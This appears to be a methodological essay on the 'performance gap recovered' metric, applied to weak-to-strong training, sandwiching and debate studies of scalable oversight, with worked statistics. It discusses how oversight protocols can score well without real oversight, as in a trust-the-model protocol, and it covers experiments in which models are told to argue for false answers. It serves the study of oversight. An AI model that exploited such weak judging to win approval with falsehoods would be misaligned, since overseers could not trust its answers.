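A score above 1 can come from an undertrained ceiling, help that only the student had, or noise. All three may have contributed to the MATH results in *How to Mitigate Overfitting*, where the weak supervisor was DeepSeek 7B Chat and the strong model was DeepSeek 67B Base.

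In the first stage of the paper's method, the supervisor answers each training problem ten times, and the student trains only on problems where one answer was common enough. In the second stage, this trained student answers the discarded problems, again ten times or so each, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the confident answers from both stages. These are the scores on 500 test problems:

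| Training | Accuracy (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 16.8 | 66 |
| Ceiling: fine-tuning on correct labels | 19.6 | 100 |
| First stage, best threshold | 21.2 | 120 |
| Both stages, best thresholds | 21.8 | 127 |
| A further round | 22.4 | 134 |

The ceiling model was trained on correct solutions to the same problems. The paper gives one set of training settings, with two passes through the data, and no separate settings for the ceiling. For the students, it reports seven thresholds for the first stage and 13 combinations for both stages. The students were thus tried in many more configurations, and a similar search might have raised the ceiling.

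The students may also have had better training data than the ceiling model. Their supervisor was a chat model, which DeepSeek had already trained further to answer questions, so its step-by-step solutions could pass on some of that training. The ceiling model started from the base model and trained only on the dataset's solutions. The students also trained on selected problems, while the ceiling model trained on all of them. Training the ceiling model on correct solutions to the selected problems would show how much the selection contributed.

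Luck probably also helped some students beat the ceiling. The best two-stage student solved 109 of the 500 problems and the ceiling solved 98. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was 41 problems, so each extra problem solved adds 2.4 points to the student's PGR. In a repeat test on 5,000 problems, the same student scored 20.9% and the ceiling 20.12%. The student's PGR fell from 127% to 107%, and its lead over the ceiling shrank to 0.78 percentage points, which is small enough to need an error bar. Of the ten two-stage students tested on both sets, six beat the ceiling on the small set but only three did on the large one.

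The paper attributes the lower PGRs on the larger set to the supervisor's lower score (9.34%), but that explains only part of the fall. Lowering the floor alone would have reduced this student's PGR from 127% to 121%. The rest of the fall came from a lower student score and a higher ceiling.

Help for the student can be easy to overlook. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Their confidence loss also uses the knowledge that the two answers are equally common, which made a significant difference in a few settings. The data split can also help the student. If the ceiling trains only on the half that the supervisor labels, it learns nothing from the half used to train the supervisor, while the student learns some of what is in that half through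 the supervisor's labels.

A supervisor may also have information that the strong model lacks. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions the ceiling model gets 80 right and the supervisor gets 60 right, including ten that the ceiling model gets wrong. A student that combined their correct answers would get 90 right, for a PGR of 30/20 = 1.5. The attainable ceiling would then be 90, and 80 would be the strong model's score without information from the supervisor.

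Reaching 90 would be difficult. Exactly one of the two models is right on 40 questions, and the student would have to side with the supervisor on the ten it gets right and against it on the other 30. The supervisor can also add less if the models mostly know the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models is a problem for oversight more generally.

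### Equal averages, different answers

A student with a PGR of exactly 1 also may not have learned what the ceiling model knows. If both get 80 of 100 questions right, they may be right on the same 80, or they may share only 60 correct answers, with each getting 20 right that the other gets wrong.

Let p be the share of questions that only the ceiling model gets right, and q the share that only the student gets right. Then C − S = p − q, so the unrecovered share of the gap is

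1 − PGR = (p − q) / D

PGR depends only on the difference between p and q. A student with p = q = 0 and a student with p = q = 0.20 both score 1, although on a fifth of all questions the second student is wrong and the ceiling model is right.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a different field. It studies models that score too high because they saw test questions during training, and techniques meant to restore the scores they would otherwise have had. Researchers usually judge these techniques by comparing the treated model's average score with that of a clean model. If a technique leaves scores too high on half of the questions and makes them too low by the same amount on the other half, the averages match even though no question is back to its clean level.

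Hou and colleagues instead compare the models question by question. They sample many answers to each question and estimate each model's solve probability, the chance that a sampled answer is correct. They average the absolute differences between the two models' solve probabilities, so that differences in opposite directions don't cancel.

They also group the questions by the clean model's probability of solving them and weight each group equally. Otherwise, questions that the clean model never solves can dominate the result. Their clean Llama-2 model never solves nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions, so a broken model that fails every question would match it perfectly on that quarter.

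A student could be compared with its ceiling model question by question. Two ceiling models trained with different random seeds would also disagree on some questions, so their disagreement is a natural baseline for the student's disagreement with its ceiling. Grouping the questions by how likely the ceiling model is to solve them would then show where a student with a PGR of 0.9 falls short. It may be slightly less reliable on every question, or it may fail on most of the hard ones, where the weak supervisor is likely to be least useful.

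## Floors and ceilings in sandwiching and debate experiments

Most sandwiching and debate experiments test whether a judge (a person or a weaker model) answers questions better with a stronger model's help. The stronger model might chat with the judge, argue for an answer or criticise one. These experiments do not train a student, so S in the PGR formula is the judge's accuracy with help.

The two natural floors are the judge's unaided accuracy and the strong model's unaided accuracy. PGR measured from the first shows whether the help improved the judge, and PGR measured from the second shows whether the judge added anything to the model. The ceiling is harder to choose, because these experiments have no student to retrain on correct labels. It could be an expert's accuracy, the same judge's accuracy with information that the experiment normally hides, or the strong model's accuracy.

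### People with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard multiple-choice questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY, with and without a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the assistant had the full text. Four people worked on each task, with one sample of 100 questions for use with the assistant and another for use without it.

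Bowman and colleagues published the accuracies a year before PGR was introduced. The PGRs in the last three rows are new calculations from those accuracies, with expert accuracy as the ceiling.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (%) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, zero-shot (%) | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method (%) | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model (%) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
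| Expert, published estimate (%) | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| PGR from person alone | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| PGR from zero-shot model | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| PGR from best-prompted model | 0.40 | 0.37 |

When the floor is the person-alone score, participants can get a positive PGR by copying the assistant. On QuALITY, someone who always gave the best-prompted model's answer would score 66.9%, for a PGR of 18.3/44.9 = 0.41. The participants did better, partly by asking for quotations and checking them against the story. Showing that this checking added something requires using the model's accuracy with the best available prompt as the floor.

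Pooling the participants' answers changes the floor too. Confidence-weighted voting raised assisted accuracy on MMLU to 78.0%, which gives a PGR of 0.63 if the floor is the average person's unaided accuracy of 57.2%. But voting also raised unaided accuracy to 66.0%, and with that as the floor, the PGR is only 0.50.

Neither ceiling comes from the experiment. The 90% for MMLU is the benchmark creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score. If the true figure were 85%, the PGR measured from the person-alone floor would be 0.65, and if it were 95%, 0.48. The "experts" who set the QuALITY ceiling are ordinary readers who read the stories without a time limit.

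The floor depends on who counts as a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues excluded one MMLU participant for scoring 84% without help and one QuALITY participant for scoring 89%. Including them would have made the average unaided scores about 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. Sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply, and the excluded QuALITY participant was only 4.5 points below the ceiling. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to observe cases where the assistant does not help.

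These results also show why the strong model's own accuracy can fail as a ceiling. On MMLU, the zero-shot model and the unaided person both scored 57.2%, so the gap would be zero and the ratio undefined, even though the two together scored 18.2 points higher. On QuALITY, using the best-prompted model as the ceiling would give a PGR of 28.2/18.3 = 1.54. The PGR can exceed 1 because a judge who contributes knowledge or checks the model's claims can score higher than the model.

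### Gaps made by hiding a text

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks an answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on two-answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote it to the judge, and an automatic tool marked which quotations were genuine. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

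In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a language model judge was 48% accurate without help, 54% with consultancy and 75.6% with debate. Given the full story, the judge reached 92.5%. They report a PGR of about 60% for debate, with the unaided judge as the floor and the judge with the story as the ceiling. Their main accuracies give a similar figure for debate, (75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48) = 0.62, and 0.13 for consultancy.

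The floor and the ceiling here are measured with the same judge. A judge that reads poorly has a lower ceiling as well as a lower debate score, so the ratio isolates how much of the benefit of reading the story the judge gets from the debate.

The calculation is less secure for human judges, who scored 60% without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had the story. They cite 89% for readers in the original QuALITY study and call it a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Those readers also chose among four answers instead of two. These are the PGRs with 89% and with two higher ceilings:

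| Assumed ceiling (%) | PGR, debate | PGR, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 95 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A PGR of 0.97 would mean that debate was almost as good as reading the story, but the way Khan and colleagues selected the questions makes 0.7 or 0.8 more believable. The floor is also approximate, because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions. People remember stories, so Khan and colleagues could not ask them the same questions with and without a debate.

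Much of the recovery in these experiments depends on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. A high PGR may therefore mainly reflect the judge's access to reliable extracts from the text, in which case it would be weak evidence about whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

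### Gaps in ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of gap on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debater was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Three tasks hide an article from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In that version of GPQA, the article is an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks have no article, so any gap comes from the models' abilities: MMLU, ordinary GPQA, a version of the GSM8K mathematics problems, the PrOntoQA logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The ninth task, MMMU, combines text and images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

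The unaided judge's accuracy is the floor on all nine tasks, but only the three tasks with articles have a measured ceiling, which is the judge's accuracy when given the article. Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not calculate PGRs. On the hidden-article tasks, three of the judges did better with debate than alone but worse than with the article, so their PGRs lie between 0 and 1. Gemma7B did no better with debate than alone, so its PGR is zero or negative.

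On the five text-only tasks without articles, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemma7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse, and the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). If the debater's own accuracy were the ceiling, Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge would have a gap of zero, because its accuracy would be both the floor and the ceiling.

These tasks have correct labels, so 100% can always serve as the ceiling. PGR is then (S − W)/(100 − W), the share of the judge's errors that the help removed. This fraction is easy to calculate, but it counts questions that the debaters could not answer either, so a method looks worse when tested with weak debaters. For GPQA, the judge's accuracy after reading the expert explanations could be another ceiling. But the debaters in the ordinary version do not have those explanations, so they may be unable to bring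 a judge up to that level.

The judges' mistakes suggest that the two kinds of gap test different things. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had used its evidence badly, so the judge did not receive what they needed. In PrOntoQA, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 failures and traced 11 to logical errors by the judge, which better access to the facts would not have fixed. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

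Khan and colleagues had also tried debates in which the debaters were more capable than the judge. Claude 2 was no more accurate on MMLU after reading GPT-4 debaters' arguments than it was zero-shot. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing a weaker judge's accuracy after a debate with its own few-shot or step-by-step accuracy, and using consultancy as the baseline when a text is hidden from the judge.

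### Consultancy and the agent score difference

Consultancy is a popular baseline because comparing debate with an unaided judge is unfair in hidden-text tasks, where the unaided judge has less information. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that consultancy does not solve this problem, since debate may beat it only because hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes this critique and says such baselines could induce automation bias, an undue trust in automated advice.

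The consultant could instead choose which answer to defend, but then judge accuracy depends on how honest current models are. Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test on GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so the judge would be right equally often. If the model's own accuracy is the ceiling, OpenTrust has a PGR of exactly 1 even though the judge provides no oversight.

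Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better the model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Researchers run the protocol twice on each question, telling the model to defend the correct answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. Let p_T be the judge's probability for the correct answer when the model defends it, and p_F the judge's probability for the wrong answer when the model defends that. Then

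ASD = log p_T − log p_F

In the paper's example, the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, so ASD = log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. OpenTrust gets an ASD of 0 because the judge believes the model completely in both runs. An unaided judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 gives the wrong one 0.2 in either run, so the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.2) ≈ 1.39.

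Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of them with a calculator. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithm with a Brier score, which is based on squared errors. The average scores were 1.37 to 1.42 for debate, 1.24 for the unaided judge and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. By this measure, consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate, was much worse than giving the judge no help.

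The Brier version is closer to ordinary judge accuracy than the argument for it suggests. Their formula simplifies as follows:

−[(p_T − 1)² + p_F²] + [p_T² + (p_F − 1)²] = 2(p_T − p_F)

If a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, the judge's average belief in the correct answer is ½[p_T + (1 − p_F)] = ½ + ½(p_T − p_F). This average increases with p_T − p_F, so the version of ASD that uses this difference ranks protocols in the same order. The logarithmic version can rank them differently because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities. For example, the (p_T, p_F) pairs (0.60, 0.40) and (0.95, 0.75) both have a difference of 0.20, but their logarithmic ASDs are 0.41 and 0.24.

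ASD measures whether a model trained to win the judge's approval would gain by telling the truth, which PGR does not measure. It requires no ceiling and no assumption about how often the model lies, but it does not show how much improvement was possible. In the GSM8K test, the unaided judge already reached most of the score obtained with debate, and an easier set of questions would probably raise both scores. Sudhir and colleagues use a separate measure, expected judge score, to estimate how much of the model's ability the protocol preserves.

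The metric also depends on models lying convincingly when researchers tell them to. If they lie badly, p_F is too low and the protocol looks safer than it is. An average can also hide rare questions on which the protocol strongly rewards lying, so Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too.

### Whether there is a gap to recover

Even a clearly more capable model may have little to offer a judge who only has to say whether an answer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and a weaker model judged it. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, deciding for itself whether the answer was right and giving reasons. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its own answer.

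They scored verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. The F1 score for each kind of verdict combines its precision (the share of those verdicts that are right) with its recall (the share of cases calling for that verdict that receive it). The solve rates in the table show how often each model could solve the tasks itself.

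| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain of debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.74 | 0.65 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.68 | 0.59 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.63 | 0.13 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.61 | 0.29 | +15.7 |

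The first two pairs have the same nine-point gap in solve rates, but debate helped one by 14 points and had no significant effect on the other. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge was with only the problem and the proposed answer. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had little or no such advantage.

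For a PGR, this suggests using the judge's macro-F1 without a critic as the floor and the critic's own macro-F1 as the ceiling. If the two are about equal, there is almost no gap to recover, and a ratio based on solve rates would wrongly imply that the debate was at fault. A judge may spot errors that the critic missed, so the judge's score could exceed this ceiling.

A gap in classification is not enough if the judge ignores the arguments. In the pairs where debate helped, judges usually checked the critic's claims. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of the consultancies it judged correctly, but in only 31% of the debates it judged correctly. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0, but the judge rejected the objection on the mistaken grounds that the program handled that case separately.

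This explanation rests on only five pairs, so it may not hold generally. The consultancy baseline was also sensitive to the prompt. Elasky and colleagues had encouraged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct answers. This artificially lowered the consultancy score and accounted for part of the original gain. Under a simpler prompt, the gain for the two larger Qwen models shrank but remained significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper on the same study, reports gains of 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairs, compared with about 14 to 16 in the earlier write-up.

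A narrow capability gap between debaters and judges may also explain the mixed results that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports with language models as judges. The paper suggests that some of its debaters were not much more capable than the judges.

The judge's ability can change which technique works best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. The collaborative method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones, and the same reversal would appear in PGR scores.

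## Small gaps, error bars and averages over tasks

The calculations so far have treated W, S and C as known numbers, but an experiment only estimates them. Each accuracy comes from a limited set of test questions and one or a few training runs. With new questions and a new random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples), all three would typically shift by about a point. One extra point for the student raises the PGR by only 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 if the gap is 2 points.

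### The standard error of one score

PGR rises by 1/D for each point added to the student's score. It falls by PGR/D for each point added to the ceiling and by (1 − PGR)/D for each point added to the floor. Small errors e_S, e_C and e_W in the three scores therefore combine to give

error in PGR ≈ [e_S − PGR × e_C − (1 − PGR) × e_W] / D

If the errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

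var(PGR) ≈ [var(S) + PGR² var(C) + (1 − PGR)² var(W)] / D²

Statisticians call this kind of straight-line approximation the delta method.

An accuracy p measured on n questions has variance p(1 − p)/n. With 1,000 questions and accuracies near 80%, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.00016, which gives a standard error of about 1.26 points. At a PGR of 0.5, the sum in brackets is 1.5 times this variance, and its square root is 1.55 points. Dividing by the gap gives a PGR standard error of about 0.52 for a 3-point gap and 0.08 for a 20-point gap. With the 3-point gap, a measured PGR of 0.5 is compatible both with a student that did worse than its supervisor and with one that scored above the ceiling.

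Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions but only twice the gap, so it is usually easier to pick two models whose scores are further apart. The bracket is smallest at a PGR of 0.5, so PGRs far from 0.5 are the least certain. At a PGR of 3, the standard error for the 3-point gap is about 1.6.

The DeepSeek run on MATH had a gap of 8.2 points and 500 test questions. Its best two-stage student had a PGR of 1.27, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.36 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 1.97. The interval includes 1, so the result is no evidence that the student beat its ceiling. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* concludes from a repeat test on 5,000 questions that the small set is reliable. However, 12 of the 13 students tested on both sets had a lower PGR on the large one, and the average drop across all 13 was about 0.11. The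 students all shared a floor and a ceiling, so an error in either would have shifted all their scores together.

A shared floor and ceiling do less harm when comparing two methods on the same pair of models, since the comparison needs only raw accuracy, which errors in W and C do not affect.

### Shared questions and training seeds

The errors usually aren't independent, because the three models answer the same test questions. If those questions happen to be unusually easy, W, S and C all come out too high. The weights in the error formula are 1, −PGR and −(1 − PGR), which sum to zero, so an equal error in all three scores cancels.

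If correctness on each question has correlation ρ between every pair of models, and the three accuracies are about equally noisy, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error for the 3-point gap falls from 0.52 to 0.37. If the individual answers are available, researchers can calculate the standard error without assuming a value for ρ. For each question, s, c and w are 1 if the respective model answered correctly and 0 if not. The standard error of the PGR is the standard deviation of s − PGR × c − (1 − PGR) × w across questions, divided by D√n.

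This error bar still leaves out the variation from retraining the three models with different seeds. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24 mixtures of reasoning data, with five seeds per mixture. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.7 to 3.9 points on a single reasoning domain. Even a standard deviation of one point across seeds in each of W, S and C would raise the standard error of the recovered score at the 3-point gap from 0.37 to 0.55.

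Resampling can cover both sources of error. In each round, a program draws n test questions at random with replacement and uses the same draw for all three models, which preserves the correlation between their answers. It also draws from the available training runs, recalculates W, S and C, and stores the result. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the stored values estimates the error.

Each student learned from a particular supervisor run, so resampling should draw the two together. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one per candidate answer. Items from the same question are not independent, so they should also be drawn together. With only three seeds, resampling underestimates the seed variance by about a third on average.

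Error bars in published results may not measure the noise in individual scores. In their comparison of stopping rules on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues show median PGRs across all tasks and model pairs, with error bars for the standard error of the mean. Those bars reflect how much PGR varies across settings, so they would not reveal that a particular task's score was mostly noise.

### Gaps close to zero

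The delta method assumes that the errors are small compared with the gap. With 1,000 questions, accuracies near 80% and independent errors, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.79 points. If the true gap is 3 points, the measured gap will be within one point of zero in about 12% of repeats. It will be negative in about 5% of repeats, which reverses the sign of the score.

PGR has heavy tails because its denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that PGR exceeds a large value t falls only in proportion to 1/t. PGR then has no finite mean or variance, so a standard error of 0.52 describes the middle of its distribution at best.

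It is safer to average W, S and C over the seeds first and then calculate a single PGR. If you calculate a PGR for each seed and average the results, one seed with a tiny gap can outweigh all the others.

### Fieller's interval

A method named after the statistician E. C. Fieller avoids the division. Take a candidate value θ for the true PGR and calculate

L(θ) = (S − W) − θ(C − W) = S − θC − (1 − θ)W

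If θ is the true PGR, L(θ) differs from zero only because of errors in the three scores. L(θ) is a weighted sum of accuracies, so it is approximately normal however small the gap is. If the errors are independent, its variance is var(S) + θ² var(C) + (1 − θ)² var(W). Fieller's 95% interval contains every θ for which L(θ) is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

Finding the endpoints means solving a quadratic equation in θ. The interval is finite only if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. These are the results for a measured PGR of 0.5, with 1,000 questions and accuracies near 80%:

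| Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Standard error of PGR | Delta-method 95% interval | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.52 | −0.51 to 1.51 | Every number |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.39 | −0.26 to 1.26 | −1.08 to 2.08 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 0.26 | −0.01 to 1.01 | −0.12 to 1.12 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

For gaps of 10 points or more, the two methods nearly agree. For the 3-point gap, the delta method gives a wide but finite interval. The correct interval is infinite because the data do not rule out any value: if the gap may be zero, the student may have recovered any fraction of it.

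### The same problem in medical statistics

Medical statisticians met this problem with a very similar ratio. Some trials measure an intermediate or surrogate endpoint, such as a biomarker, because the outcome that matters takes too long to appear. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, examined how to check whether such an endpoint accounts for a treatment's effect. Their measure, the proportion of the treatment effect explained, is

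1 − (effect remaining after adjusting for the surrogate) / (total effect)

PGR can be written in the same form as the medical ratio, 1 − (C − S)/(C − W), where the gap, C − W, is the total effect and the student's shortfall, C − S, is the effect that remains. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that the medical ratio is undefined when the total effect is zero. Like PGR, the medical ratio can exceed 1.

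According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, the confidence interval for the proportion explained will be wide unless the treatment effect is more than four times its standard error. The matching rule for PGR is a gap of at least four times its standard error. This rule is fairly lenient, because if the three scores are equally noisy and the gap is exactly four standard errors, Fieller's interval for a measured PGR of 1 still runs from 0.57 to 1.74.

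Many published gaps would fail even this test. With accuracies near 80% and independent errors, a 20-point gap needs about 130 questions to reach four standard errors, a 5-point gap needs about 2,050, and a 3-point gap needs about 5,700. The gap in the DeepSeek run was 3.6 standard errors. These figures ignore seed noise.

In later medical work, Freedman used simulations to compare Fieller's method with the delta method for the ratio's confidence interval (*Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*). Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the ratio with two separate quantities, as Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues recount. One of them, the relative effect, links the treatment's effects on the two endpoints. For PGR, the simplest step in that direction is to report the raw gain and the gap next to the ratio, each with its own error bar.

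### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

If the measured gap is negative, researchers can decline to report a PGR. Guo and Yang (2024) did this for two of the 16 combinations of models and datasets in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They asked the weak supervisor each question in several versions and used the consistency of its answers to estimate how reliable each label was. They then trained the student either on only the half of the questions with more consistent answers (filtering) or with more weight on the more reliable labels (re-weighting).

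In both invalid cases, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. On the ETHICS dataset of moral judgements, Mistral-7B scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 86.5%. The plain student scored 22.5 points below its supervisor, but its PGR would have been 7.8. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, Mistral-7B scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%.

Mistral-7B was probably not weaker than Llama3-8B on these two datasets. Guo and Yang also used it as a student of Llama2-7B, where its ceilings were 90.2% on HellaSwag and 89.8% on ETHICS, both higher than Llama3-8B's. Fixing this problem requires a different pair of models.

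Checking only the sign of the gap still allows scores that are as poorly founded as the ones it excludes. HellaSwag had 5,000 test questions, so the gap of −0.3 points has a standard error of about 0.6 points if the errors are independent. If the ceiling had been 0.6 points higher, the gap would have been positive, and the table would have shown a PGR of 2.0 for the filtering student and −9.3 for the plain one.

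The same pair of models had a gap of +1.0 point on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which is about 13 of the 1,319 test questions and less than one standard error. Guo and Yang report these PGRs to three decimal places:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | PGR | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.6 | 0 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.2 | −2.432 | Below −0.03 or above 2.11 |
| Re-weighting | 12.4 | 0.847 | Every number |
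| Ceiling | 12.6 | 1 | |

The last column is a new calculation that assumes independent errors. The plain student's interval has two pieces because the student scored below its supervisor by slightly more than the noise, and the sign of the gap is unknown. The PGR is negative if the gap is positive, and large and positive if the gap is negative. Raw accuracy is more informative here. Re-weighting beat plain fine-tuning by 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that it helped.

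### Dropping tasks with small gaps

A stricter rule would leave out every task whose measured gap is below some threshold, say 5 points. This removes the most extreme scores but introduces a bias, because a task near the threshold is more likely to stay in if noise has widened its gap. In the remaining tasks, the measured ceiling therefore tends to be too high and the measured floor too low.

Suppose many tasks each have a true gap of 3 points and a student that recovered none of it. With the same noise as before, about 13% of the tasks would pass the 5-point threshold, and their measured gaps would average 5.9 points, which is 2.9 too high. Half of that excess comes from a floor that is 1.45 points too low, so the students would seem to have gained 1.45 points, for a PGR of about 0.25. Students that had recovered the whole gap would get about 0.75. If the floor and the ceiling are equally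 noisy, the threshold pulls every score towards 0.5.

One way to avoid the bias is to measure the gap twice, with different test questions and training runs, then select tasks using the first measurement and compute the PGR using only the second. The average still covers only tasks with large gaps, so it leaves out those where the gap is small because the test is saturated.

Removing one task can change which method looks best. In the 14 combinations for which Guo and Yang report PGRs, the mean is 0.27 for filtering and 0.39 for re-weighting. Without the GSM8K result with the 1-point gap, the mean is 0.37 for filtering and 0.35 for re-weighting.

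### Mean, median and pooled ratio

The ordinary mean gives every task the same weight, however uncertain its score. For example, task A has W, S and C scores of 60, 70 and 90, so its PGR is 10/30 = 0.33. Task B has scores of 88, 91 and 90, so its PGR is 3/2 = 1.5. The mean PGR is 0.92, which suggests that the method recovered nearly all of the performance gap.

The alternative is to add up the gains and the gaps before dividing:

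pooled PGR = Σ(S − W) / Σ(C − W)

For A and B, the pooled ratio is (10 + 3)/(30 + 2) = 0.41. It is the mean of the tasks' PGRs weighted by gap, so A counts 15 times as much as B. It also equals the PGR of the average accuracies. With 1,000 questions per task and independent errors, the standard error is about 0.07 for the pooled ratio and about 0.44 for the unweighted mean of the PGRs. Nearly all of the error in the unweighted mean comes from B.

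The pooled ratio can include tasks with a negative gap, as long as the total gap is large. But it treats a point of accuracy on one task as equal to a point on another. Multiplying all of one task's scores by 10 would give that task ten times the weight in the pooled ratio, while leaving the mean and median of the per-task ratios unchanged. Pooling therefore makes little sense for tasks with different metrics, such as accuracy and a chess rating.

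As a compromise, Burns and colleagues took the median over their 22 language tasks. One absurd score cannot move the median far, and the units do not matter. With their confidence loss, the median recovery was nearly 80%, so half of the tasks did at least that well, but the median does not show how badly the others did. Burns and colleagues mention datasets on which the confidence loss did not help much or made results worse.

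The three averages can disagree about whether a method works at all. These are the results for the same 14 combinations from Guo and Yang, calculated from their tables:

| Method | Mean PGR | Median PGR | Pooled PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.38 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Filtering | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Re-weighting | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Plain fine-tuning usually recovered some of the gap, so its median is positive. On ETHICS, however, the students scored between 5.6 and 18.5 points below their supervisors, and these losses outweighed all the gains elsewhere, making the pooled ratio negative. The mean is even lower because some of the failures were on tasks with small gaps. Including the two combinations marked invalid lowers the pooled ratio to −0.34, because one of them was the 22.5-point loss.

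If the tasks share a metric, the pooled ratio is the best single number to report; otherwise, the median is better. The mean is reliable only if every gap is many standard errors wide. None of the three is a substitute for a table of W, S and C for each task, which lets readers calculate all three.

### Counting closed gaps

Some studies count how many gaps a method closed instead of averaging. Xu and Zheng show how much this count depends on the definition of "closed". Their gaps are differences between one model's accuracies in two domains, so they are not PGRs, but measuring them involves the same choice between differences and ratios.

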